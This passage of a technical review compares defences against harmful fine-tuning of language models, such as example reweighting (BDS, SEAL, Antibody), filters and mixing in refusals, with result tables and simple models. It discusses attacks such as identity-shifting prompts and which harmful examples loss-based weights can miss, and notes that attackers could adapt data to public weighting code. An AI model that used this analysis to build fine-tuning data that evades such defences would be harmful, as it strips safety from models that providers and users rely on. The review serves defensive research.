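| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 | 10.9 |
| BDS | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At harmful ratios from 0.3 to 0.9, BDS's HS stayed between 1.2 and 1.6, while Booster's rose to about 76. At a ratio of 0.10, BDS also scored 1.3 on Gemma2-9B, 0.9 on Qwen2-7B, and at most 2.3 on the other three main tasks. HS is based on 1,000 prompts, so a score of 1.2 corresponds to twelve harmful answers, and differences between these BDS scores mean little.

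The plain SFT scores match, to the last published digit, those Huang and colleagues reported in *Booster*, so Hu and colleagues probably reused them. This is common practice, but differences in code or in the starting model could then account for part of the gap.

A model can also have a low HS without refusing every unsafe request. Hu and colleagues tested a BDS model on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe prompts that look unsafe. GPT-4 judged that the model refused 89% of the unsafe prompts and fully answered 11%. Some of those answers were harmless. When a prompt asked why immigrants should not be allowed on the same plane as white people, the model replied that they should be. HS counts harmful answers, so such a reply would not raise it.

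BDS trains on refusals and the user's data at once, while plain SFT and Booster train on refusals first and then only on the user's data, so comparing BDS with them doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. BDS also seems to have no separate stage of safety training, since Hu and colleagues describe it as operating only during fine-tuning and contrast its joint training with the two stages of plain SFT. If so, its refusals don't literally survive fine-tuning, because the model learns them during fine-tuning, along with the user's task.

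This would explain the result when Hu and colleagues removed the safe set and kept the weights. HS was 77.9 at a harmful ratio of 0.10 and 78.1 at 0.30, far above the 33.7 of plain SFT at 0.10. The model had presumably never learned to refuse, so the number of harmful examples in the user dataset made almost no difference. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that harmful examples no longer have high losses when the model has not learned safe behaviour, so the scheduler weights them wrongly. Both explanations may be true, and under either one the weights provide no protection without the refusals.

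In another ablation, Hu and colleagues kept the refusals but removed the weights, and trained the model on the plain mixture. At a harmful ratio of 0.30, HS was 11.2 without weights and 1.2 with them. Plain SFT already had an HS of 61.7 at a ratio of 0.20. If its HS is at least that high at 0.30, training on refusals accounts for at least 50 points of BDS's improvement over plain SFT, and the weights account for about 10. The weights still matter in practice, because they prevented about nine in ten of the harmful answers that remained with mixing alone.

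The runs with Gaussian priors suggest that the learned weights account for a larger share of the improvement, about 60%. The weights in these runs probably stayed almost equal, and at a ratio of 0.10 their HS was between 20 and 22, compared with 33.7 for plain SFT.

These estimates don't fit together well, because nearly equal weights gave a higher HS at a harmful ratio of 0.10 than plain mixing did at 0.30. The two experiments probably differ in something besides the weights, such as how much the whole user dataset counts relative to the refusals. The cleanest control would fix every softmax weight at $1/N$ and leave the rest of BDS unchanged.

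### A fixed total for the user's data

That control would also test a side effect of softmax. The weights sum to one, so the user dataset has the same total influence relative to the safe set whether it contains 1,000 examples or 10,000. In an ordinary mixture, each additional harmful example reduces the relative influence of the refusals.

This may explain why dataset size affects BDS so little. With 10,000 user examples, 3,000 of them harmful, HS was 1.3 for BDS and 77.2 for Booster. The learned weights surely helped, but equal softmax weights would also have stopped 3,000 harmful examples from outweighing 1,000 refusals.

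When every user example is harmful, the scheduler has no benign examples to favour, yet Hu and colleagues report an HS of 1.8 for BDS, against 76.6 for Booster. The scheduler could still favour milder examples, or concentrate the weight on a few that the model then memorises, but most of the protection probably comes from the run's 5,000 refusals.

Fewer refusals can be enough when some of the data are benign. In a test at a harmful ratio of 0.10, HS stayed below 2 even with only 100 examples in the safe set. Each training step uses ten user examples. If it also uses ten refusals, a standard run of 2,000 steps goes through the safe set about 200 times. Teaching a model to refuse the kind of request in BeaverTails therefore doesn't seem to require much data.

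The test may be easier than it appears. Nguyen and colleagues point out that in earlier work the BeaverTails examples used for safety training, the attack and the evaluation overlap. Hu and colleagues follow that earlier setup, so the overlap probably affects their results too. It could lower HS because the model memorises refusals to some of the test prompts. It could also make the scheduler's task easier, because an answer to a request that is refused in the safe set directly conflicts with that refusal and tends to have a high loss.

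The second effect can't be essential, since BDS had an HS of at most 1.9 when the harmful examples came from two other collections. The first effect would still apply, because the safe set again came from BeaverTails.

Hu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the weights separate harmful from benign data. They plotted the weights for harmful ratios from 0.2 to 0.9. Almost all the harmful examples had low weights and most of the benign ones had higher weights, even when 90% of the dataset was harmful. This suggests the scheduler can identify harmful examples on SST2, although the benign responses there are single-word labels, which may make them easier to distinguish. The plots don't show how much the separation contributes to refusals once the model also trains on a safe set.

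### Antibody: the weights without continued refusals

Antibody does not train on refusals during fine-tuning, so it has to rely more on its weights to preserve them. Nguyen and colleagues added its components one at a time, fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples from GSM8K with a harmful ratio of 0.20, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Version | HS (%) | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
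| Plain SFT | 23.94 | – |
| With the flatness term in safety training | 13.02 | 10.92 |
| With example weights as well | 4.44 | 8.58 |
| With the refusal term as well (full Antibody) | 1.24 | 3.20 |

The weights account for 8.58 of the 22.70 points, or 38%. This share depends on the order in which the components are added, because a later component has less HS left to remove. The flatness term cut the remaining HS by 46%, the weights by 66% and the refusal term by 72%. If the weights also removed 66% without the flatness term, they would lower HS from 23.94 to about 8.2, a reduction of almost 16 points. But they might remove much less without it, because they depend on the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

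One useful further experiment would combine the weights with ordinary safety training, to test whether a provider could use them on a model it hasn't specially prepared. Another would combine both safety-training terms with plain SFT on the user's data. The refusal term is meant to keep the weights of harmful examples low, but training on more refusals could also protect the model directly, so without this second experiment we can't tell how much of the last 3.20 points is due to the weights.

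The weights could also reduce HS by slowing all learning, as training on less data seems to have done in the SEAL experiments. Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence against this. Under plain SFT, the loss fell on both benign and harmful training examples. Under Antibody, it fell on the benign ones but stayed high on the harmful ones, so the slowdown was selective. However, this comparison used the complete method, which includes a flatness term that is also supposed to slow the learning of harmful examples.

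On GSM8K, Antibody's HS stayed between 0.95 and 1.29 as the harmful ratio rose from 0 to 0.25. It averaged 1.12, compared with 16.53 for plain SFT, 5.62 for Booster and 4.41 for Lisa. Antibody's HS was similar on two other models, at 0.62 for Qwen2-7B and 0.91 for Gemma2-9B.

The exception is AlpacaEval, where Antibody's HS of 24.18 was better than that of plain SFT (39.48) and Booster (36.91) but worse than Lisa's (11.44). Lisa doesn't weight examples but trains repeatedly on the safe set, so on this task repeated exposure to refusals protected the model better than Antibody's weights and special safety training did.

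The longer training on AlpacaEval can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues also trained for 100 passes in their default setting, on GSM8K, and HS stayed below 10. That run had more training steps because its dataset was larger. Something about the task must therefore contribute. The printed weight formula's bias towards short answers is a plausible cause. BDS also ran for 100 passes on AlpacaEval and had an HS of 2.3, though at a harmful ratio of 0.10.

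Antibody's protection also weakens at high learning rates. HS stayed low as Nguyen and colleagues raised the learning rate from the default of $10^{-5}$, but began to rise substantially at $10^{-4}$. A provider that sets the learning rate can avoid rates this high, unless a user's task requires them.

### How refusals and weights divide the work

A simple model helps to explain why mixing in refusals goes a long way and what weights add to it. Suppose that the language model can't distinguish the harmful requests in the user dataset from those in the safe set. It therefore answers all of them with the same probability $q$ and refuses with probability $1-q$. The safe set contains $M$ refusals, and the user dataset contains $h$ harmful answers, each of which counts $w$ times as much as a refusal. Training minimises

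$$-M\log(1-q) - w\,h\log q, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad q = \frac{w\,h}{M + w\,h}.$$

With 1,000 refusals and 300 harmful answers at full weight, $q$ is 23%. To reduce it to 1.5% by mixing alone, the provider would need about 19,700 refusals, roughly 66 for each harmful answer. Cutting the weight of each harmful answer to a twentieth has the same effect with the original 1,000 refusals. This is the main argument for weighting over plain mixing. The provider doesn't know how many harmful examples the dataset contains, so it can't know how many refusals to add.

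The formula is only a rough guide, because real models can tell many requests apart and start with tendencies of their own. Hu and colleagues measured an HS of 11.2 for the mixture of 1,000 refusals and 300 harmful examples, about half the predicted value. Qi and colleagues measured 23.0% with equal numbers of safety and harmful examples, again about half of the predicted 50%.

In the exact bilevel solution that Xiao and colleagues analyse, conflicting examples get zero weight, so $w$ and $q$ are both zero however many refusals there are. Plain mixing leaves $w$ at one and can only increase $M$.

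For a method that doesn't train on refusals during fine-tuning, $M$ is zero and $q$ equals one for any positive weight. The language model would eventually learn to give harmful answers however small their weights, so reweighting can only delay this. Antibody recalculates its weights for every batch, and if those on harmful examples keep shrinking, the delay may last well beyond the end of a normal run. Its weaker protection at high learning rates fits this account, because the model learns the harmful answers in fewer steps when the rate is higher.

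How a provider mixes in the refusals also matters. On SST2 with a harmful ratio of 0.20, Lisa had an HS of 39.1, whereas the plain mixture in the BDS ablation had an HS of 11.2 at a higher ratio of 0.30. Lisa trains on user data in separate stretches, which gives the model time to drift away from its refusals, while the plain mixture includes both kinds of data in every step. Lisa alone is therefore too weak a baseline for a weighted method, which should be compared with a well-tuned mixture.

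### Why scores from different papers don't match

Hu et al. and Nguyen et al. both report results for Llama2-7B after 20 passes through 1,000 SST2 examples, with a harmful ratio of 0.20 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but their harmful scores for the same methods differ widely.

| Method | HS reported by Hu and colleagues | HS reported by Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 61.7 | 36.3 |
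| Vaccine | 55.2 | 44.2 |
| Lisa | 39.1 | 22.9 |
| Booster | 25.5 | 14.3 |

Several setup differences could be responsible. Nguyen and colleagues used 699 test prompts instead of 1,000, removed the overlap between the safety, attack and test data, and took their harmful examples from a different selection of BeaverTails. They also used batches of 16 instead of 10, so the model took 1,250 steps instead of 2,000. These choices changed the result for plain SFT by 25 points, which is more than the whole difference between Booster and BDS at this harmful ratio. An HS of 1.3 in one paper and 1.5 in the other therefore can't be used to rank BDS and Antibody.

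The table also shows that a defence may not help when other researchers test it. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, Lisa and Booster still did better than plain SFT, but Vaccine did worse. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* reports a similar result for SaLoRA, a method that adds a fixed safety module to keep fine-tuning from disturbing refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SaLoRA's harmfulness scores after fine-tuning on SlimOrca, AGNEWS and MetaMathQA were 0.425, 0.310 and 0.376, compared with 0.426, 0.291 and 0.371 for plain SFT, so the method made practically no difference.

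Reweighting methods need the same kind of independent test. Hu and colleagues do not compare BDS with SEAL experimentally, and the main comparison by Nguyen and colleagues includes neither method. A useful rerun would give every method the same starting model, safe set and number of training steps, and include training on a plain mixture of user data and refusals.

The SOT experiments score harmfulness on another scale, from 0 to 1, and start from chat models that already have extensive safety training. The paper reports a better balance of safety and task performance than its baselines. Its combined score is the mean of (1 − harmfulness) and (helpfulness / 5). For plain SFT on SlimOrca, harmfulness of 0.426 and helpfulness of 3.764 give 0.663. A method that raised helpfulness by half a point could therefore make harmfulness worse by 0.1 without lowering the combined score, so the harmfulness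 scores are more useful than the combined score for judging whether refusals survive.

The example weights can account for little of SOT's gains, because the formula as printed gives nearly equal weights to the examples that remain after selection.

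## Is downweighting better than removing examples?

SEAL and SOT learn a weight for each example and then discard the fifth of the user dataset with the lowest weights. BDS and Antibody keep every example and reduce the influence of those that look harmful. Which approach is better depends on how often a method misjudges examples and how much damage a harmful example can still do at a small weight.

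### The cost of a wrong decision

A filter can remove a benign example (a false positive), so the model never learns from it, or keep a harmful one (a false negative), which then gets full weight in training. Hu and colleagues argue that soft weights make both errors less damaging, because a doubtful example gets an intermediate weight.

This argument depends on how the damage grows with the weight. Suppose an example is harmful with probability $\pi$. At weight $w$ it does $wb$ of good if it is benign and $wc$ of damage if it is harmful. The expected benefit is

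$$w\,\big[(1-\pi)\,b - \pi c\big],$$

which is a straight line in $w$. The best weight is then always zero or the maximum, and a filter with the right threshold does as well as any soft weighting. Intermediate weights help if small amounts of harmful data do disproportionately little damage. They are a poor compromise if the first small amount does most of the damage.

Both patterns occur. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama3-8B different amounts of safety training, then fine-tuned each version on 1,000 user examples. The table shows the resulting HS.

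| Harmful ratio | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 safety examples | 4.9 | 48.1 | 78.2 | 79.8 |
| 10,000 safety examples | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 |

After light safety training, cutting the harmful ratio from 0.3 to 0.1 still leaves more than half of the HS. After heavier training, the same cut removes almost three quarters of it. Soft weights should therefore work better on a model with thorough safety training. (This is only a rough guide, since fewer harmful examples aren't quite the same as more examples with smaller weights.)

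### Where to put the cutoff

A filter that ranks examples also needs a cutoff. Hu and colleagues point out that a provider can't choose the right percentage of examples to keep without knowing what fraction are harmful, and that a score threshold is hard to tune because scores vary widely.

SEAL's main experiment avoided this problem because it kept 80% of a dataset in which about 80% of the examples were ordinary. The next table shows what the same cutoff would do with other proportions of harmful examples, even if the ranking were perfect.

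| Harmful ratio | Harmful share of the kept data | Benign examples lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 16% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 37.5% | 0% |

Keeping too little data may do less harm than keeping too much. When Shen and colleagues kept 20% of the data instead of 80%, using a selector trained on Phi-3-mini, Merlinite-7B's gain over plain SFT on the user's task fell from 5.8 to 3.3 win-rate points. A provider who doesn't know the harmful ratio could therefore choose a strict cutoff, at least for a dataset of 112,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, a strict cutoff could reduce task performance more.

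Soft weights don't need a cutoff, but they still separate examples that gain weight from those that lose it. In BDS, an example tends to lose weight if its loss is above the weighted mean. Some examples are always above the mean, so benign examples lose weight even in a dataset with no harmful ones.

### BDS against filters

Hu and colleagues compared BDS with two filters that try to detect harmful examples. One prompts a language model to judge whether fine-tuning on each example would be harmful. The other is Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning (SAFT), which Choi, Du and Li (2024) introduced in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*.

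SAFT runs each user example through the language model, records its internal representation $z_i$, and subtracts the average over the dataset. It then finds the direction $v_1$ in which the examples vary most and gives each example the score

$$s_i = \langle z_i, v_1\rangle^2.$$

SAFT removes examples whose score exceeds a threshold. A more general version averages the score over several directions. Choi and colleagues chose the threshold and the number of directions using 100 labelled examples.

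SAFT's score does not measure harm, so the method has to assume that harmful examples lie far from the average, which is plausible only if they are a minority. Suppose the harmful and benign examples form two tight clusters a distance $d$ apart, and a fraction $p$ of all examples is harmful. The average then lies $pd$ from the benign cluster and $(1-p)d$ from the harmful one, so a harmful example's score is $((1-p)/p)^2$ times that of a benign one. This factor is 81 at $p = 0.1$, about 5 at 0.3 and 1 at 0.5, and above 0.5 SAFT would remove the benign examples first.

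Harmful and helpful examples may not form separate clusters. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that activations from harmful and helpful prompts occupy overlapping regions. SAFT's results are also modest. At a harmful ratio of 0.25, it lowered the harmfulness score (HS) from 39.9 to 28.8, while removing the same number of examples at random lowered it to 37.9.

The table shows the comparison that Hu and colleagues report for SST2.

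| Method | HS, $p = 0.1$ | FA, $p = 0.1$ | HS, $p = 0.3$ | FA, $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 35.2 | 90.0 | 40.5 | 89.7 |
| SAFT | 27.6 | 91.3 | 29.6 | 90.9 |
| BDS | 1.2 | 93.7 | 1.2 | 93.3 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the filters' high harmful scores to harmful examples that the filters missed, and their lower FA to benign examples that they removed. But all four harmful scores for the filters are identical to those that Choi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7b-Chat after fine-tuning on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. Hu and colleagues probably copied them. If so, the table compares harmful scores from different user datasets.

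Missed examples also can't explain SAFT's score in the original experiment. Choi and colleagues simulated a perfect filter by training a model on only the examples labelled benign. At a harmful ratio of 0.3, the model's HS was still 32.0, no better than SAFT's. On SST2, a perfect filter would leave only benign data, and plain SFT on benign data has an HS of 1.3, about the same as BDS, but a lower FA.

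The judge was weak. It seems to have been the same 7-billion-parameter model that Choi and colleagues were fine-tuning. At a harmful ratio of 0.1, filtering with this judge gave the same HS as plain SFT, and when they used Vicuna-7B, another chat model, the filter removed most of the dataset. We can infer little from this failure about filters with better judges.

Hu and colleagues also tested DSIR, which they describe as deterministic data curation. Its HS ranged from 46.2 to 58.6 on four tasks, while that of BDS stayed below 3. On SST2, DSIR scored 56.1, far worse than plain SFT at 33.7. This is probably because DSIR favours examples worded like the safe set, which here consisted of harmful requests with refusals. It would therefore have preferred the harmful examples to the film reviews in SST2. The problem is a poor choice of reference data rather than a weakness of filtering in general.

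BDS has a further advantage in these comparisons because it trains on refusals during fine-tuning. Training on the same mixture without weights gave an HS of 11.2 at a harmful ratio of 0.3, well below either filter's score.

Ham and colleagues tested a much stronger filter. They trained Llama Guard 3, a moderation model with 8 billion parameters, on BeaverTails and Alpaca and used it to remove harmful examples before fine-tuning on GSM8K. At a harmful ratio of 0.5, this lowered the HS of plain SFT from 71.3 to 1.5, with no loss of FA. It also lowered the HS of SafeInstr from 53.7 to 1.1 and that of Lisa from 49.2 to 1.3. These scores are as low as those of BDS, so a provider with a good filter may not need learned weights on such data.

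The filter was trained on the same collection that supplied the harmful examples, though BDS has a similar advantage through its safe set. Moderation models are less dependable on unfamiliar data. Ham and colleagues measured the F1 score, which is high only if a filter catches most harmful prompts and flags few harmless ones. The standard Llama Guard 3's score ranged from 89.7% on one set of attack prompts to 9.3% on another. BDS doesn't depend on a trained classifier, and its HS stayed below 2 when the harmful examples came from other collections.

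### A small weight is still a dose

Removing a harmful example eliminates its influence, while giving it a small weight lets its influence accumulate over repeated passes through the data. On each pass, the example changes the parameters by roughly the step size times its weight times its gradient. If the gradient stays about the same, 20 passes at a twentieth of the normal weight add up to one full-weight pass. BDS and Antibody use 20 passes on most tasks.

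One pass may be enough to cause damage. With 100 harmful examples in the dataset, one pass corresponds to showing the model 100 harmful answers at full weight. The smallest attack by Qi and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-Chat needed only 50 (ten examples, five passes), although its training data had no benign examples to counteract the harmful ones.

The early passes matter most if the weights start out equal. Under SEAL's softmax update, $\omega_j$ falls by $\alpha\sigma_j(\ell_j - \bar\ell)$ in a full-batch step, so the weight $\sigma_j$ falls by about $\alpha\sigma_j^2(\ell_j - \bar\ell)$ and shrinks more slowly as it gets smaller. If the example's loss stays a fixed amount above the mean, the weight declines in proportion to one over the training time, for example as 1, 1/2, 1/3 over successive passes.

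The table adds up the weights of one harmful example, in units of full-weight passes.

| Weight in each pass | Total after 20 passes | Total after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout (plain SFT) | 20 | 100 |
| 0.05 throughout | 1 | 5 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0 (removed) | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the weight in the 20th pass is also 0.05, but the example has had 3.6 times as much influence as one whose weight was 0.05 from the start. A plot of final weights, such as the one Hu and colleagues use to show that BDS separates harmful from benign data, therefore understates how much the model has learned from the harmful examples. In BDS, training on refusals can reverse some of this learning.

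### Do weights lose their effect in long training?

A more fundamental objection is that downweighting may lose its effect as training continues. Importance weights are fixed numbers that multiply each example's loss, usually to correct for an unrepresentative dataset. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) found that these weights influence a deep network early in training, but that their effect diminishes over successive passes if the network can separate the training data. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not.

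A simple calculation shows why. Call the amount by which the score of the correct answer exceeds the others the margin, $m$. Once the model is confident, its loss is roughly $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ changes this to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m + \ln(1/w))}.$$

A weight of 0.05 has the same effect as adding $\ln 20 \approx 3$ to the margin. Training pushes the harmful example less, so its margin ends up about 3 below that of a benign example. When the benign margin is 3, the harmful margin is about zero and the model hasn't learned the harmful answer. If training continues until the benign margin is 30, the harmful margin is about 27 and the model has learned both answers.

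Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain the finding through the kind of solution gradient descent favours, and extend the theory to weights optimised together with the model. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that weights still matter over a finite number of training steps. It also cites a method with learned weights that its designers found effective in networks with more parameters than training examples.

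Whether the objection applies to LoRA fine-tuning depends on the size of the dataset. On SEAL's 112,000 examples, the loss was still 1.27 after training, so the model was far from fitting everything. BDS typically has only 1,000 user examples. With adapters of rank 32 on two matrices per layer, a common choice, Llama2-7B would have about 17 million trainable parameters. That is 17,000 per example, compared with about 60 in SEAL, so the model could probably memorise the whole dataset. BDS uses weight decay, a form of regularisation, but at its learning rate this would shrink the parameters by only about 0.2% over a standard run.

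The refusals provide better protection. The weights' effect fades with training only if the model can fit all the examples at once, and no model can make both a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request highly probable. For such a request, the weights determine the balance between the two answers however long training lasts. Their effect can still fade for harmful requests that the model can distinguish from those in the safe set.

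Weights that keep shrinking also behave differently from the fixed weights that Byrd and Lipton tested. In the simple calculation, an example's loss after long training is roughly one divided by its total dose, which is the sum of its weights over all passes. At a fixed weight the dose grows without limit, so the model eventually learns the harmful answer. If the weight starts at 1 and halves with every pass, the dose never exceeds the equivalent of two full-weight passes. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the dose has no upper limit but grows slowly, from 5.2 after 100 passes to 9.8 after 10,000.

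This protection depends on the loss on harmful examples staying high. If the model begins to learn the harmful answers, their losses approach the mean and their weights stop shrinking. The results after 100 passes on AlpacaEval fit this explanation. HS stayed below 3 with BDS, which trains on refusals throughout, but was far higher with Antibody, which doesn't. However, Antibody was tested at a higher harmful ratio.

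### When a few examples take most of the weight

Removing examples by weight can also fail, because SEAL's selector tends to give most examples weights near zero. The gradient for each selector parameter is proportional to the example's weight, so the parameters for these examples almost stop changing. Their ranking then largely reflects an early stage of training, when the losses were less informative about safety.

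Shi and colleagues designed Scalable Bilevel Data Selection (S-BDS, a different method from BDS) to prevent this by adding the entropy term that rewards evenly spread weights. They measured the effective sample size, $(\sum_i\sigma_i)^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, which equals the number of examples when all weights are equal and one when a single example has all the weight. On SEAL's datasets, the entropy term raised the effective sample size from 21% to 78% of the number of examples.

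Shi and colleagues then tested S-BDS on HealthCareMagic-100k, a medical dataset of about 100,000 patient questions with answers from an online consultation service. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated only 28% of the answers as relatively safe, so the researchers used it to rewrite 45,000 of the answers. Clinicians checked 25,000 rewritten answers, which became the safe set. The user dataset contained the other 20,000 rewritten answers and 5,000 original ones with high-risk ratings.

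Each selection method kept 80% of the user dataset, which again matches the share of lower-risk examples. The baselines included LESS, which selects examples whose gradients resemble those of the safe set. GPT-4 judged the fine-tuned models' answers to 466 patient questions, and the table gives the percentage it rated safe.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT on all the data | 57.3 | 79.8 |
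| Random selection | 62.9 | 81.8 |
| DSIR | 62.7 | 81.3 |
| LESS | 63.1 | 82.0 |
| SEAL | 64.7 | 82.6 |
| S-BDS | 69.3 | 85.6 |

S-BDS did best on both models, and its medical performance was slightly better than SEAL's. But its lead over SEAL was only about 22 answers for Llama and 14 for Qwen, and each result comes from a single training run. If we treat the answers as independent samples, the standard errors of these differences are about 3.1 and 2.4 percentage points, so either lead could be due to chance.

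It is also unclear whether more even weights caused the improvement. Shi and colleagues report the concentration of SEAL's weights for its original datasets but not for the medical data. With fixed losses, their objective gives weights proportional to $e^{-\gamma\ell_i/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the entropy term. They set $\lambda$ to 1 and $\gamma$ to at most 0.06, so an example whose loss is 2 higher would lose at most 11% of its weight. Such weights would hardly protect a model during training, but they still rank the examples by loss. A useful baseline would therefore skip the selector and rank the examples once, by their loss under a model trained on the safe set.

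Shi and colleagues also combined removal with a simple form of downweighting. They mixed the safe set and the selected examples with 50,000 unscreened medical answers, and varied how often training drew from each part. Llama's safe rate was 38.0% when it trained only on the unscreened answers, 55.6% with an equal split and 74.7% without the unscreened answers. The share of training drawn from safer data therefore affected the safe rate much more than the choice between SEAL and S-BDS did.

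### Combining a filter with training on refusals

Ham and colleagues combine a filter with continued safety training. Their method first trains a teacher, a separate language model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. An extra loss term pushes the teacher's representations of harmful requests towards a "refusal feature", the difference between the average representations of harmful and harmless requests, and pushes those of harmless requests away from it. This trains the teacher to separate the two kinds of request, whereas SAFT relies on a separation that may not exist.

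The provider then fine-tunes a base model that has had no safety training. The teacher removes user examples whose requests are too close to the refusal feature. On the safe set, the model learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution over the next token, a technique called distillation. With $M$ safe examples, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\alpha T^2}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(P^{\text{teacher}}_m \,\|\, P^{\theta}_m\big), \qquad w_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

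The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the teacher's, $T$ is a temperature that softens both distributions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term.

On GSM8K with a harmful ratio of 0.5, HS was 0.9 with the teacher and 7.3 when the base model trained on the same kind of mixture without it. An ablation separates the contributions of the filter and distillation:

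| Version | HS (%) | FA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | 47.9 |
| Distillation only | 2.2 | 46.2 |
| Filter only | 0.6 | 46.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 49.0 |

The filter accounts for the improvement in safety, while distillation raises FA once the harmful examples have been removed. Ham and colleagues suggest that the filter alone lowers FA because it leaves less user data, which increases overfitting.

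The teacher misclassified 23% of the harmless requests in AlpacaEval as harmful, compared with at most 5% of those in GSM8K, SST2 and AGNEWS. FA on AlpacaEval was still higher with the teacher (72.1) than without it (64.4). Distillation may have made up for the examples lost to these errors, so the higher FA doesn't show that losing them did no damage.

A provider could use both methods, because the filter's zeros and ones appear in the same place in the loss as the learned weights in BDS. The filter would remove clearly harmful examples, so they would have no influence, and soft weights would apply to borderline ones. The 23% of harmless AlpacaEval requests that the teacher misclassified would be a good test of whether this recovers useful data without letting harmful examples back in.

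## Which harmful data can example weights miss?

SEAL and BDS set an example's weight from its loss alone. They can protect a model only if harmful examples are harder to fit than benign ones when a model is also learning to refuse. Hu and colleagues expect this to be true for any attack strategy. They argue that all harmful data share an "unsafe behavior", meaning a high loss under a model with safety training. But some harmful examples may have a low loss, and some benign ones a high loss.

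### Two kinds of error

An example's loss under the safety-anchored model has two parts:

$$\ell_j(\theta) = u_j + c_j, \qquad u_j = \ell_j(\hat\theta), \qquad c_j = \ell_j(\theta) - \ell_j(\hat\theta)$$

The auxiliary model's loss, $u_j$, reflects how unpredictable the response is, and the loss gap, $c_j$, reflects how much the example conflicts with the safe set.

BDS and SEAL's memory-efficient variant compare $u_j + c_j$ with the weighted mean loss $\bar\ell$. A harmful example therefore gains weight whenever this sum is below $\bar\ell$. This can happen despite a real conflict if the response is predictable enough. A benign example with no conflict loses weight whenever $u_j > \bar\ell$. SEAL's full algorithm compares only $c_j$ with the weighted mean of $c_j$.

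The table applies both rules to four invented examples with equal weights. The mean loss is 1.43 and the mean gap is 0.55.

| Example | $u_j$ | $c_j$ | Loss | Weight, using the loss | Weight, using the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign one-word label | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | rises | rises |
| Benign open-ended answer | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | falls | rises |
| Harmful answer, similar requests in the safe set | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.8 | falls | falls |
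| Harmful answer, nothing similar in the safe set | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | rises | rises |

The auxiliary model corrects the error on the open-ended answer, but neither rule catches the last example. The safe set contains no refusal that conflicts with that example, so the losses don't indicate that it is harmful. Antibody and SOT miss similar kinds of harmful examples.

The user's task also matters because it largely determines the mean loss. Suppose 10% of the examples are harmful and have an average loss of 2.0. If the benign responses are labels with a loss of 0.05, the mean is about 0.25, so a harmful example with a loss of 0.5 loses weight. If the benign responses are instead open-ended answers with a loss of 1.2, the mean is 1.28, and the same example gains weight.

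### Tests on unfamiliar harmful data

Hu and colleagues tested BDS on harmful examples from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations, and AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. The safe set still came from BeaverTails. In a separate test, they added an identity-shifting prompt, which gives the model a new persona, to every fine-tuning example. The table compares the HS of BDS and Booster in these tests.

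| Harmful data | Harmful ratio | BDS | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.1 | 1.5 | 26.8 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0.3 | 1.9 | 28.4 |
| AdvBench | 0.1 | 0.8 | 18.2 |
| AdvBench | 0.3 | 0.9 | 19.5 |
| Identity-shifting prompt | 0.1 | 1.6 | 16.2 |
| Identity-shifting prompt | 0.3 | 1.5 | 48.4 |
| Identity-shifting prompt | 0.6 | 1.5 | 77.4 |
| Identity-shifting prompt | 0.8 | 1.7 | 77.4 |

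BDS did about as well here as on its standard data, so the harmful examples don't have to come from the same source as its refusals. However, FA was between 92 and 94 in every run, which suggests that the user's task was SST2. SST2's labels are short, so any free text stands out by its loss. The same tests on AlpacaEval would be more informative.

The scores may also be a poor measure of what the model learned from the new data. Hu and colleagues normally compute HS on BeaverTails prompts. If they did so here, the scores measure whether the model still refuses requests like those in its safe set, not whether it learned to continue text in a toxic way. The identity-shifting test has a different limitation. The prompt is part of the instruction, and only the response counts towards the loss. Every example had the same prompt, so there is no obvious reason for it to change which examples have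 the highest loss.

Nobody designed these tests with knowledge of the weighting rule. The two collections and the identity-shifting attack predate BDS, and the red-teaming conversations in SEAL's experiments predate SEAL. In the threat model of Hu and colleagues, the attacker chooses the content and proportion of the harmful data but doesn't adapt them to the defence. The results are therefore good evidence about harmful data that get into a dataset by accident, but weaker evidence about a determined attacker. Both methods have public code, so an attacker could find out how they set the weights.

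### Benign data that weaken refusals

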